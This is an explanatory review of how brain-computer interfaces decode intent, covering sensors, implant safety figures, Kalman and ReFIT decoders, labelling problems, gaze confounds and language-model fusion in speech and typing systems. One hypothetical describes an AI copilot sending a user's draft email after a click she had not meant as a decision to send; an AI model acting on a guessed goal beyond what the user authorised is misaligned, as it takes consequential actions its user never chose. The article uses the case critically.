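# Inferring user intent from neural signals in closed-loop brain-computer interfaces

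## Brain-computer interfaces and the meaning of intent

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer, a robot or a synthetic voice. Most people with an implanted BCI have lost movement or speech to a spinal cord injury, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Their brains still produce much of the activity that normally accompanies reaching or talking. The BCI uses an algorithm called a decoder to estimate from this activity what the person is trying to do.

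Neural signals are noisy, and the estimates decoded from them are often incomplete. Engineers increasingly fill the gaps with language models, which predict likely words, and with AI copilots, which use context to infer the user's goal and carry out part of the action. A sentence or movement produced this way can depend as much on the software's guess as on the user's brain activity, so researchers need to specify what the software is guessing. They usually call it "intent", but they use that word for several different things.

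### Once round the loop

In 2004, in an early clinical trial called BrainGate, surgeons placed a small array of electrodes in the brain of a patient with a spinal cord injury high in the neck. The array had 96 recording electrodes, according to *Brain-computer interface* (2026), a review written for clinicians. *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration* (Muirhead, Layard Horsfall and colleagues, 2024) uses this trial to explain how decoding works, but warns that current decoders are far more complicated.

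The electrode array sat in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. Each electrode picked up spikes, the brief electrical discharges of one neuron or a few neighbouring ones. Software then converted the raw voltage into a firing rate for each source, which the decoder used as input. Engineers call this step feature extraction.

Firing rates are useful because many neurons in the motor cortex have a preferred direction. One source in the BrainGate recordings fired faster when the participant was cued to move a cursor up but not down, and another did the reverse. The decoder combined the rates from all the sources into two numbers, one for horizontal and one for vertical movement, and the computer used them to move the cursor.

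The participant was watching the screen and, if the cursor veered left of the target, would naturally try to push it right. That changed the firing rates, which changed the decoder's next estimate. In a closed loop like this, the system acts on its estimate, the user perceives the result, and the user's brain activity changes in response.

The team first had to fit the decoder. They asked the participant to imagine tracking a cursor that a team member was moving, and matched the participant's neural firing rates to the cursor's direction. Then they gave the participant control and refined the match as the participant steered. They had to repeat the fitting at the start of every session because the relation between firing and intended movement shifts over time, a problem known as drift.

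### What different sensors pick up

Electrodes inside the cortex are one option among several. According to Muirhead and colleagues, an implant carries more risk than a sensor outside the skull but gives finer spatial and temporal resolution.

| Method | What it picks up | Noise and stability | Main physical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, electrodes on the scalp | Summed electrical activity of very large groups of neurons | The skull blurs the signal; eye and face muscles add their own | No surgery |
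| MEG, magnetic sensors outside the head | Magnetic fields from similar activity | Less blurring, but the fields are very weak and usually need a shielded room | No surgery |
| Electrodes on the cortex (electrocorticography, ECoG) | Average activity of many neurons under each contact | Less detail than spikes, but steadier | Surgery through the skull, with possible bleeding or infection |
| Electrodes on a stent in a vein beside the cortex | Similar averaged activity, through the vein wall | Weaker than at the surface | Clotting or narrowing of the vein |
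| Intracortical electrodes | Spikes from single neurons or small groups | Most detail; the signal shifts and often decays | Electrodes pierce the brain, with possible bleeding, infection or seizures |

Brain signals recorded from outside the skull are hard to decode, and one sign of this is the amount of data required. Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* describes a system that decodes typing from MEG. Nine volunteers each spent ten hours in the scanner and together typed about 22,000 sentences, and the company still calls the recordings noisy.

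*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) has the best collection of safety figures for the implants. BrainGate followed 14 people with intracortical arrays for a total of 12,203 days and recorded 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. About half were skin irritation or similar changes around the incision or the connector that passes through the scalp, and no device-related infection inside the skull needed hospital treatment. SWITCH, the main trial of a stent in a vein, followed four people for a year and recorded eight mild device effects, mostly bruising and anaemia. Scans found no blocked veins. The long-term evidence for electrodes on the cortical surface is still a handful of individual cases.

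These numbers can't be used to rank the methods. Both trials average roughly one device-related event per person every six months, but only one trial's list includes serious events. Xing and colleagues chose not to pool the studies because the trials define events and count exposure differently. A one-year trial of four people is also too small to reliably detect an uncommon complication and too short to detect one that takes five years to develop.

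Hardware problems are separate from injury. Muirhead and colleagues note that in the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, some of the flexible electrode threads retracted from the brain, which left the decoder with fewer useful recording sites.

### Who uses these systems in 2026

Few people have taken part in studies of implanted brain-computer interfaces, and the count differs between reviews. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025), a systematic review, found 80 distinct implanted participants across 112 studies, with 83% of the research in the United States. Xing and colleagues cite a narrower review of long-term trials that found 67 participants and a broader one that found 214 patients.

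Companies have since added to the total:

- Neuralink announced in November 2026 that it had worked with more than 30 participants, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the implant itself remains investigational. People with ALS may be eligible. Seven earlier participants had their surgery in London in late 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.
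- Synchron, which makes the stent device, has ten people with its first-generation implant. On 12 November 2026 it paused enrolment for the second generation because of problems with the lead that connects the stent to the electronics. The Chinese-language report in 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) adds that the company had found no safety hazard and that the FDA had not ordered the pause.
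- Paradromics, a Texas company, reported in September 2026 that the first participant with its intracortical implant was using it for speech and text in real time. In October the FDA let Paradromics recruit from the whole country, through three medical centres.

People use implants to move cursors, type, speak through a synthetic voice, drive robotic arms or wheelchairs, and, in some studies, move their own limbs through electrical stimulation. Much of this still happens in research sessions with an engineer nearby, but *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a man who has used a speech implant independently for two years and works full time with it. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., 2026) found that most arrays in 14 people kept yielding decodable movement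 signals, some for as long as 7.3 years.

A user can come to depend completely on a brain-computer interface. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used a cortical-surface implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Control eventually became unreliable and she stopped using the implant, although nobody identified a technical fault.

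### Open loop, closed loop, and the trouble with stored recordings

The first step of the BrainGate fitting was open loop, meaning that the decoder's output does not reach the person while they are producing the signal. A team member moved the cursor while the participant imagined tracking it, and the participant's neural activity did not affect the cursor.

Testing on stored recordings has the same gap. Researchers can run a hundred candidate decoders on the same data without tiring a participant, and everyone can compare results. But the recorded brain activity was a response to what the participant saw on the screen at the time. If a new decoder would have sent the cursor ten degrees too far left, a live user would have seen the error and steered right. The recording contains no such correction because the participant never saw that error.

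Testing a decoder on recorded data can make it look worse or better than it is in live use. A constant leftward bias looks bad on recorded data but may hardly matter live, since the user learns to steer against it. A short delay may not lower the score on recorded data but can still be maddening in live use, because the user overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again.

Malga and Scholp (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics*, report that decoded control signals differ once the user receives feedback and continue to change with the task. They also report that decoders that adapt during live use represent intent better than decoders trained beforehand. Their narrative review relies on other researchers' experiments and does not quantify the difference, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. High accuracy on stored data is a reason to try a decoder with a person, but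 only weak evidence of how it will perform in that setting.

### Three things called intent

When engineers write that a decoder recovers intent, they mostly mean a movement the user is attempting, such as pushing the cursor left, closing a hand, or shaping the mouth for a particular sound. This sense of intent is the closest to what electrodes in the motor cortex pick up.

An attempted movement usually serves a goal, such as opening a message or grasping a cup. Many different movements can achieve the same goal. A system that infers the goal needs information besides the movement signal, because the same leftward push can serve many goals.

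Intent can also mean the decision the user endorses, the one they would stand by if they clearly saw what was about to happen. A person can want to deal with a message without having decided to send it.

Suppose a woman with ALS has drafted an angry reply to her brother and wants to read it over. She moves the cursor to the draft and attempts a click. An AI copilot in her mail program treats a click on a finished-looking draft as a request to send it, so it sends the message. The decoder made no error, and the session log would show one correctly decoded click. The copilot was even roughly right about her goal, since she was dealing with that reply. But she had not decided to send it, and she might have deleted it after rereading it.

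The objection that this asks too much of a decoder seems stronger for a plain cursor than for software that takes over more of the action. If the user steers a cursor to a button marked "send" and clicks it, the BCI seems to have done its job, even if she later regrets the message, as people with working hands sometimes do. In the example, however, she never gave a command to send. The copilot chose between two outcomes for her, and it could choose badly even with a perfect decoding score.

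The usual measurements don't show whether users endorsed what the system did. In *Toward the Clinical Translation*, 69.6% of the studies reported decoding outcomes and 62.5% reported how well participants did at a task, while only 17.9% assessed clinical outcomes. Decoding scores mostly measure how well a system identifies attempted movements, and task scores mostly measure how well participants reach goals that a researcher has set.

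### Why the true intent is rarely on record

Fitting a decoder or measuring its error rate requires knowing what the user was trying to do, but usually nobody has observed this.

During training, researchers assume that participants intend what they are instructed to do. The BrainGate team told the participant to imagine tracking the cursor and then treated the cursor's direction as the intended direction. This assumption is sensible for a motivated participant but surely false at some moments. If the participant's attention wandered for two seconds, or the imagined movement lagged behind the real cursor, the data from those moments went into the fit with the wrong label.

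Volunteers who can move offer a better check. Meta's typists pressed real keys, so the decoder's output can be compared with a record of each movement. That record can verify only the first sense of intent, the intended movement. When someone types "teh", the keystrokes accurately record the movements but not the goal of typing "the". For a person who cannot move, there are no keystrokes to compare.

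In free use, there is also no instruction specifying the target. One workaround is to infer the target afterwards, which Muirhead and colleagues call retrospective target inference. If the user ends up selecting the letter "h", the software treats the whole preceding movement as aimed at "h" and updates the decoder accordingly. This spares users much tedious calibration. But if the user was aiming for "g" and missed, the software records the miss as a success.

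Collecting more neural data doesn't by itself reveal what users intended, because a company can record brain activity continuously and still not know what the person was trying to do. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reports that Neuralink has collected over 50,000 hours of neural activity from its trial participants, and that a very large part of it had no detailed human labels.

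In speech decoding, the Paradromics participant began with copy tasks, in which the researchers chose the words and could check the output against them. Later she chose her own words and talked with her grandchildren on the phone, and only she knew what each sentence should have been. An accuracy figure for free conversation, such as the one for the man Constantin describes, therefore depends on the user's own confirmations and corrections. If a user leaves a nearly right sentence uncorrected because fixing it takes too much effort, the measured accuracy will be too high.

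## How a decoder turns neural activity into a command

Movement decoders rely on the directional tuning of neurons in the motor cortex. A tuned neuron fires most when an attempted movement points in its preferred direction, and less the further the movement points away from it. Georgopoulos and colleagues found this in monkeys in 1982, according to the review *Neuroprosthetics*. Engineers usually measure the tuning of a channel, which is everything recorded at one electrode.

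In a simple model, a channel's firing rate differs from baseline in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the attempted direction and the channel's preferred direction. For example, a channel whose preferred direction is right might fire 10 spikes per second above baseline when the user attempts to move straight right. It would then fire 8 above baseline for an attempt 37 degrees above the horizontal and also for one 37 degrees below it, so this channel alone cannot distinguish the two. A second channel with the same peak, tuned to up, can distinguish them because it fires 6 spikes per second above baseline for the first attempt and 6 below baseline for the second.

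### From firing rates to a velocity

A linear velocity decoder multiplies each channel's change in firing by a weight. Suppose the weight is 0.5 cm/s for each extra spike per second:

- horizontal velocity = 0.5 × 8 = 4 cm/s
- vertical velocity = 0.5 × 6 = 3 cm/s

The decoded velocity is (4, 3) cm/s, so the cursor moves at 5 cm/s in the direction the user intended, 37 degrees above the horizontal. If the user tries to move the cursor left, activity on the first channel drops below baseline and the horizontal velocity becomes negative.

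A real decoder does the same with many more channels. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* (Willett, Young and colleagues, 2019) describes a decoder used by people with one or two 96-channel arrays. It multiplies a list of neural measurements by a table of weights with two rows, one for horizontal velocity and one for vertical. A channel that prefers a diagonal direction has a weight in both rows.

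*Neural control of computer cursor velocity by decoding motor cortical spiking activity* found that two people with tetraplegia steered a cursor more accurately when the decoder estimated its velocity than when it estimated where the cursor should be.

Decoders often count spikes in windows of about 50 milliseconds, so an increase of 8 spikes per second adds only 0.4 spikes per window on average. A single stray spike raises the measured rate by 20 spikes per second, which in the two-channel decoder adds 10 cm/s, twice the speed the user wanted. Averaging over a hundred channels reduces this error considerably, but the cursor still jitters unless the decoder also averages over time.

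### The Kalman filter and the cost of smoothing

The Kalman filter is the standard way to average over time. It rests on two equations:

- xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + wₜ
- yₜ = H xₜ + qₜ

Here xₜ is the intended velocity at time t and yₜ is the list of firing rates. The first equation describes how velocity carries over from one moment to the next, where A sets how much persists and wₜ is random change. The second describes tuning, where H gives the firing rates that each velocity should produce and qₜ is neural noise.

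At each step, the filter predicts the new velocity from the previous one and calculates the firing that velocity should produce. It compares this with the firing the electrodes recorded, then shifts its estimate part of the way towards the velocity that would explain the recording. The shift is smaller when the channels are noisier.

The prediction is a prior, an estimate of what is likely before the decoder uses the current neural signal. Even a plain cursor decoder therefore has a built-in assumption that the user wants to keep doing roughly what they were doing a moment ago. This is usually true in the middle of a movement but false when the user wants to stop or turn.

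How much this costs is easiest to see in the simpler form that Willett and colleagues used. Once a velocity Kalman filter has settled, it amounts to a linear decoder plus smoothing:

vₜ₊₁ = α vₜ + (1 − α) β uₜ

The new cursor velocity mixes the old velocity vₜ with the newly decoded command uₜ. The gain β scales the speed, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the smoothing. One setting the team tried was α = 0.95. If a decoder with this setting updates every 20 milliseconds and the user abruptly switches from pushing right to pushing left just as hard, the cursor keeps moving right for about 0.27 seconds. This delay adds to the user's reaction time.

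In 134 blocks of cursor control by three people with paralysis, more smoothing made the cursor take longer to reach the target, but it followed a straighter path and was easier to hold there. Higher gain had the opposite effects. The best setting depends on the task. Small targets call for more smoothing and lower gain than large ones.

The window length that best predicts recorded data may not give the best live control. Willett and colleagues cite an experiment in which 150-millisecond windows gave the best predictions offline, but 20-millisecond windows gave the best live control, presumably because users could correct errors sooner. The experiment used able-bodied volunteers whose arm movements drove simulated neurons, so the exact figures may not apply to implants. In *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012) chose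 short windows partly because of results from that simulator and partly because later tests in monkeys agreed with them.

### Where the training labels come from

Fitting the decoder's weights requires examples of neural activity paired with the velocity the user intended. For a paralysed user, researchers infer the intended velocity from the instructions they give, as in the first BrainGate fitting. They usually show a target, ask the user to aim at it, and fit the decoder as if the user were aiming at it at every moment.

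In *Replay of Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex*, the researchers represented the user's intention in each time window as a unit vector from the cursor to the target. They made no assumption about speed. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, from 2026, still uses the line from cursor to target as a proxy for intent and describes the choice as a heuristic.

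Even with an attentive user, some of these labels must be wrong. When a target jumps, the label changes at once, but the user needs a moment to see the change and react. When noise pushes the cursor sideways, the label immediately points back towards the target, although the user has not yet noticed the error. Labeling errors that are spread evenly in all directions mostly average out over hundreds of movements, but the fitting procedure builds consistent ones into the decoder's weights.

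### ReFIT: correcting the labels after the fact

Gilja and colleagues proposed an influential improvement, the recalibrated feedback intention-trained Kalman filter, or ReFIT. They start with an ordinary decoder, which they can fit while a monkey moves its arm or watches a cursor move. The monkey then steers the cursor with this decoder. Afterwards, the researchers rotate each recorded cursor velocity to point straight at the target, keeping its speed the same, but set the velocity to zero for times when the cursor was on the target. They then refit the decoder to the altered velocities.

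In the two-channel example, suppose the decoder produced (4, 3) cm/s while the target lay directly to the right. ReFIT changes the label to (5, 0) cm/s. If the "up" channel keeps firing this way whenever targets are on the right, refitting will give that channel some rightward weight.

The decoder's training labels assume that the user always wants to move straight to the target and then keep still. *Human motor decoding from neural signals* calls the resulting estimate of intent a "pseudo-ground truth" because it comes partly from the output of a decoder that may be wrong. A pseudo-label is a label that a system makes from its own guess about the user.

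In the two monkeys, ReFIT at least halved the time needed to reach and hold a target, compared with an ordinary velocity Kalman filter, and raised the success rate from 95% to over 99%. Most of the gain came from better stopping. With the ordinary filter, the cursor reached the target only a little later, but it often overshot and had to come back.

The straight-line rule applies only to the training data. During use, the decoder receives no information about target locations. One monkey could therefore steer around barriers with a decoder fitted to straight reaches, succeeding on 75% of trials, compared with 77% using its own arm. Refitting the decoder on the barrier task with the same rule would have mislabelled the monkey's intended direction whenever it took a detour.

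*Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* describes a later variant trained directly on a monkey's arm movements. The researchers still rotated each velocity towards the target, even where they had measured the arm following a curve. The variant can match ReFIT's performance. In this method, "intent" refers less to the movement the monkey attempted and more to its goal.

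*Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* points out that ReFIT's labelling rule corrects the direction of each label but takes the speed from the old decoder until the cursor reaches the target. In simulations by Willett and colleagues, repeated refitting made the decoder worse. The gain fell and the smoothing rose with each round, so the cursor grew more sluggish. A different labelling rule gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to ReFIT.

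ReFIT's second change removes the effect of the cursor's position on firing, but this seems to matter little for people with paralysis. *Brain-machine interface cursor position only weakly affects monkey and human motor cortical activity in the absence of arm movements* found that a similar correction helped monkeys only when their arms were free to move, and made no difference to performance in the one person who tried it. The relabelling has remained more useful. In *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements*, it improved a neural-network decoder by 35% in two monkeys.

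### Clicks, letters and finger movements

To press a button on a screen, the user needs a discrete command, such as a click, as well as cursor movement. The decoder chooses this command from a fixed set of options, typically by giving each a probability and selecting the most probable. Many systems run several decoders at once. For example, the man with ALS in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* has one for words, one for cursor movement and one for clicks.

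Another approach is to select a key once the cursor has rested on it for a set time. Willett and colleagues simulated this for a 36-key keyboard, using a model fitted to one participant. Communication was fastest with a one-second wait, when 93% of selections were correct. Raising accuracy above 99% required a 1.6-second wait.

Typing with attempted finger movements lets a user select keys without moving a cursor across the screen. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with two BrainGate participants, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. Each had six arrays of 64 electrodes. The system distinguishes three attempted movements for each of the ten fingers (extending, flexing and curling into the palm) and assigns the resulting 30 movements to the keys of a standard QWERTY keyboard.

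A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one moment to the next, computes a probability for each character every 20 milliseconds. The screen highlights the most likely key in green. A language model then turns the character probabilities into a sentence.

The man with the spinal cord injury typed 110 characters (22 words) a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. The participant with ALS reached 47 characters a minute, according to Nature Asia (2026). Two people are too few to show how much of that gap comes from the disease. Their implants also differed: the faster typist had all six arrays in the dorsal premotor cortex, spread over both hemispheres, while the other had only two there, both on the left. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports about 39 correct characters a minute for an earlier cursor system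 and 90 for imagined handwriting.

The low word error rate also owes much to the language model. In *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues, 2026), the neural network alone got an average of 10.2% of the faster typist's characters wrong over seven sessions. If those errors were independent, about four in ten five-letter words would contain at least one.

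The character error rate stayed between 8% and 14% while the man's average speed rose from 34 to 91 characters a minute. The team recalibrated the decoder daily but kept its design fixed, and attributes the gain to his learning.

Labels are easier to get for typing than for a cursor, though researchers still have to trust the participants. In Hashimoto and colleagues' copy tasks, participants typed a sentence shown on the screen, so the researchers knew which characters to expect but not when the participant attempted each one. They estimated the timing afterwards with a model that was given the sentence, which is why its character error rate was zero. When participants typed freely, the researchers asked them what they had meant to type and entered the answer by hand.

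### Scoring well on the wrong signal

Fitting a decoder gives weight to any signal that predicts the label, whether or not that signal is related to attempted movement. People tend to look where they are aiming, so a decoder trained on cursor-to-target labels may learn to decode gaze direction.

Eye movements can mislead a decoder, especially when the recordings are made outside the skull. *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations* explains that the front of the eye carries a positive charge and the back a negative one, so a turning eye creates a signal that MEG sensors pick up. The researchers tried to decode what people were holding in memory and found that gaze position alone gave very similar results.

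*Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in earlier work on handwriting, the horizontal position of participants' eyes helped to predict which letter they were writing, because they had written the letters in a row of boxes. Using only the one EEG component that tracked this eye movement, the researchers identified the letters with 85.6% accuracy.

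They then trained a decoder on all the letters, but with examples of L taken only from the first word, and tested it on Ls from the second word. Those Ls used the same hand movement in a different position, and accuracy on them fell to chance. The ordinary test didn't reveal the problem because its training and test examples shared the same layout.

This does not justify dismissing all EEG decoding. Meng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Gaze Fixation*, had 14 people control a system by imagining movements while they looked towards the target, away from it or at the centre. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions, although so small a study could miss a modest effect. The role of eye movements in reaching studies is also disputed. Ofner, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Comment on "On the Extraction of Purely Motor EEG Neural Correlates"*, accept that eye and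 head movements can inflate accuracy but doubt that critics of their earlier experiment have shown that this happened there.

It makes sense to test whether a decoder could be relying on eye signals, as a UCLA team did with its EEG system for cursors and robot arms, and to check each person separately. In *Impact of Stimulus Features on the Performance of a Gaze-Independent Brain-Computer Interface*, decoding from eye signals alone averaged 63.0%, well below the EEG result, but it exceeded 90% for two participants.

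## How language models fill gaps in the neural signal

The language model that cleaned up the BrainGate typists' text held no information about their brains, only about which words tend to follow which.

Language models can fill gaps in the neural signal because language is predictable. Few words are likely after "a glass of", and even a poor recording can help choose among them. But people sometimes mean an unlikely word, and then the model biases the output away from it.

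### From attempted speech to a sentence

Suppose a man who has lost his speech to ALS tries to say "bring me kefir". A typical speech BCI handles the attempt in four steps:

1. Electrodes record activity in the parts of the cortex that control his lips, tongue and larynx.
2. A decoder gives every speech sound a score for each short slice of time. In the last word it may score "k" and "f" highly but leave the vowels uncertain.
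3. A language model scores the word sequences those sounds could form, according to how likely each is in ordinary English.
4. The software combines both kinds of score and shows the sentence with the highest total.

*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) reviews an early version that Herff and colleagues built in 2015. The system combined scores for speech sounds with a pronunciation dictionary and a model of short word sequences. In its best session, with a dictionary of only ten words, it still got about 25% of the words wrong.

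Typing systems such as Brain2Qwerty, Meta's system for decoding typing from MEG, work the same way but decode characters instead of sounds. When the recording is weak, the language model has to fill in more of the text, which changes the kind of errors the system makes. *Confidence-Ordering Reversal Under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites recent MEG work in which the output was fluent but its content differed from the intended text. These errors are harder for a reader to spot than garbled words.

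A system can have a strong prior without a separate language model. He and colleagues list a 2020 decoder that, with no external language model, got about 3% of words wrong for its best participant. It was tested on new repetitions of the 50 sentences it had been trained on, so the training data had already narrowed down what the person could be saying.

### The fusion rule

Engineers often combine the two sets of scores by simple addition, which they call shallow fusion:

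total score = neural score + α × prior score

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so adding them is the same as multiplying the probabilities. The weight α sets how much the language model's prior affects the total. At α = 0, the prior has no effect.

Say the neural signal favours "kefir" over "coffee" by 4 to 1, which is correct. The language model favours "coffee" by 20 to 1, because people ask for coffee far more often. The weight then decides which word the man appears to have said:

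| Weight α | Neural odds for "kefir" | Weighted prior odds for "coffee" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | "kefir" wins 4 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 4 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | "kefir" wins 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20 to 1 | "coffee" wins 5 to 1 |

The switch happens at a weight of about 0.46. Nothing in the signal changes there.

If both sets of odds are accurate, the speaker meant "coffee" on five out of six occasions like this one. Lowering the language model's weight to 0.4 would get the kefir drinker's word right and the other five wrong, so a low weight isn't right in general. "Coffee" is a good bet, even though it is the wrong word for the man who wanted kefir. Such errors will be more common for people with technical jobs, a private vocabulary or unusual names in their family.

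Improving the language model's prior helps more than lowering its weight. If the model had access to the man's earlier requests and its odds for "coffee" over "kefir" fell from 20:1 to 2:1, the combined odds would favor "kefir" by 2:1 with the prior at full weight.

The prior also matters more when the neural decoder is worse. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* used EEG data from 78 people to simulate a speller with various language models. Simulated typing speed rose by up to about 45% with a decoder trained on the user's own data, and by up to about 75% with one trained on other people's.

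### Why the remaining errors can look more certain

Many systems also compute a confidence score, which an interface could use to mark doubtful words for the user to check. In an October 2026 study, Zhang and Liu found that fusion can make this score misleading.

One study used MEG recordings of 27 people listening to English speech. For each three-second stretch of recording, a decoder had to pick the matching piece of audio out of 1,464 candidates. The study's main prior, which was not a language model, added up evidence from the preceding stretches about which sentence the person was hearing and gave every candidate from a given sentence the same bonus. Adding this prior raised accuracy from 44% to 59%, and from 22% to 30% on a Dutch dataset.

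The gap between the two highest total scores served as the measure of confidence in each output. This seemed to work well, since in a random pair of one correct and one incorrect output, the correct one had the larger gap 87% of the time.

The results were different when the analysis covered only windows the decoder had got wrong before fusion, and compared the errors that fusion fixed with those that remained. When the right answer had started second or third on the decoder's list, a fixed error had a larger gap than a remaining one 70% of the time. When it had started between 21st and 50th, the figure was 39%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the remaining errors tended to look more certain than the fixed ones. In nearly half of the errors that remained after fusion (46.6%), the right answer had started below 20th place.

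The cause is arithmetic. Suppose the prior can favour one candidate over another by at most 4 points:

- In one window, the right answer starts 3 points behind the leader. The prior gives it the full 4 points, and it wins by 1.
- In another, two wrong answers are level at the top and the right answer is far behind. The prior favours one of the wrong answers by 4 points, and it wins by 4.

The language model prior raises the scores of both the correct output and a wrong one, but most of the correct output's increase only makes up for its lower starting score, while all of the wrong output's increase adds to its lead. In one real case, fusion moved the correct output from 40th place to 7th, but a wrong output still ranked first, and the gap between the top two outputs grew from 0.07 to 3.54.

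Rescaling the confidence score can't fix this, because it leaves the outputs in the same order. Keeping the neural decoder's score separate from the language model's can help distinguish errors the language model corrected from those that remained. Among windows where the right answer initially ranked 21st to 50th, the gap in the language model's scores before fusion ranked a corrected error above an uncorrected one 94% of the time.

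Zhang and Liu then built a decoder that outputs a short list of candidates, or nothing when its confidence is low. It produced a list for 56.7% of windows when it used only the fused gap, and for 74.5% when it also used the separate scores. In both cases, about 92% of the lists contained the right answer.

That recovery was much weaker when a word-level language model, which is closer to what a speech BCI uses, replaced the main prior. When the decoder supplied the preceding words, that model's scores distinguished errors that were fixed from errors that remained only 53% to 70% of the time.

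The same experiments exposed a second problem, which may matter more in practice. The language model helps much less when the preceding words it is given contain decoding errors. When the researchers gave it the true preceding words, accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points. When they gave it the decoder's predicted words, accuracy rose by 1.25 points at the weight they selected, and at a higher weight it fell below the level without a language model. A live system should lose less of the gain, since it can use fused text as context and the user can correct mistakes along the way.

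All of this work was done offline, with people who were listening rather than trying to speak, and nobody saw or reacted to an output. The arithmetic applies wherever software adds a prior to neural scores, but the size of the effect in live use is unknown. Brain-to-text systems more generally show signs of related problems. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* reports that current fused systems do not reliably distinguish correct from incorrect predictions. Zhang and Liu report that Huang, Narasimha and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, found confident errors in the neural decoder itself. If an interface asks users to check only low-confidence words, they will have to catch errors like these without its help.

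### How much of the output comes from the brain

*What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much a decoder relied on brain signals by replacing MEG recordings with random noise of the same length. The decoder still picked the correct next piece of text 66.3% of the time, compared with 90.6% with real recordings. The sentences had different durations, so the decoder could identify them from the length of the recording. When the researchers made every recording the same length, accuracy fell to 5.1% for real MEG and 1.5% for noise. Chance was 0.05%, so there was probably some real signal, but most of the original score came from recording length.

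Scores for similarity of meaning can be just as inflated. The same team found that always outputting "the the" scores 0.87 on one popular measure, slightly above the roughly 0.84 reported for text decoded from MEG.

They then moved to the audio-matching task with the shortcuts removed, and added context as a separate step to measure its contribution. Context raised accuracy from 44% to 52%. Its benefit shrank from 8.6 points to zero as they blended more unrelated brain activity into the recordings, because context was only amplifying evidence from the brain.

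This reassuring result doesn't carry over to language models. The experiment drew its context from neighbouring stretches of the same brain recording, whereas a language model adds information from outside the recording and can produce a plausible sentence with no brain signal at all.

Language models' contribution has been measured more directly in the P300 speller, an EEG system that flashes rows and columns of letters on a screen. The brain produces a characteristic response about 300 milliseconds after the letter the person is attending to lights up, and the software uses the timing to identify the letter. In *Quantifying large language model influence in brain computer interface communication for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues used 25 language models to re-decode 3,373 stored selections by 47 people with ALS, who might use such a system. According to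 Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026), the language model accounted for an average of 8.6% of the shift in the letter probabilities, and the neural signal for the rest. In 4.4% of selections, the combined system chose the right letter where the neural evidence alone would have missed it.

The neural signal therefore contributed much more than the language model here. The language model's median share was only 2.9%, which suggests that it had little effect on most selections and a large effect on a few. However, the 4.4% counts only the letters that the language model corrected. Judging whether it helped users overall would also require counting the letters that it changed from right to wrong.

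Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026) summarises a second study from the same group, with far worse results. In it, 20 language models tried to correct messages containing simulated typing errors. The messages used vocabulary that people with ALS had chosen to store. The models changed the meaning of 2.2% of messages when the input had no errors, and 60.3% when 40% of characters were wrong. Once 20% to 30% of characters were wrong, fluent errors outnumbered useful corrections. Of the outputs to which the models assigned at least 90% confidence, 28.4% were unfaithful to the original. Rules that made the models edit cautiously or decline to answer helped, but the best of them still left 18% of messages altered.

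The two results can both be right because the language models were used differently. In the speller, the model could only influence the choice of one letter, and strong neural evidence could outweigh it. In the clean-up test, the model could rewrite the whole message, but it received damaged text without neural scores, so it could not distinguish letters decoded with high confidence from near-random guesses. The clean-up test involved no patients, and its simulated errors may be easier or harder to fix than real ones. Still, the comparison is a good argument for passing neural scores to the language model along with the text.

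Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published in September, ask something different: how much of what a person might want to say can a system convey? Their measure multiplies two things:

information conveyed = chance that the system supports the intended word × information conveyed about supported words

In their example, a user might want any of 1,000 equally likely words. One system supports 50 of them and decodes those perfectly, so it conveys 0.05 × log₂ 50, or 0.28 bits per intended word. Another supports all 1,000 and is right half the time. It conveys 3.98 bits per intended word, about fourteen times as much, although its accuracy looks much worse.

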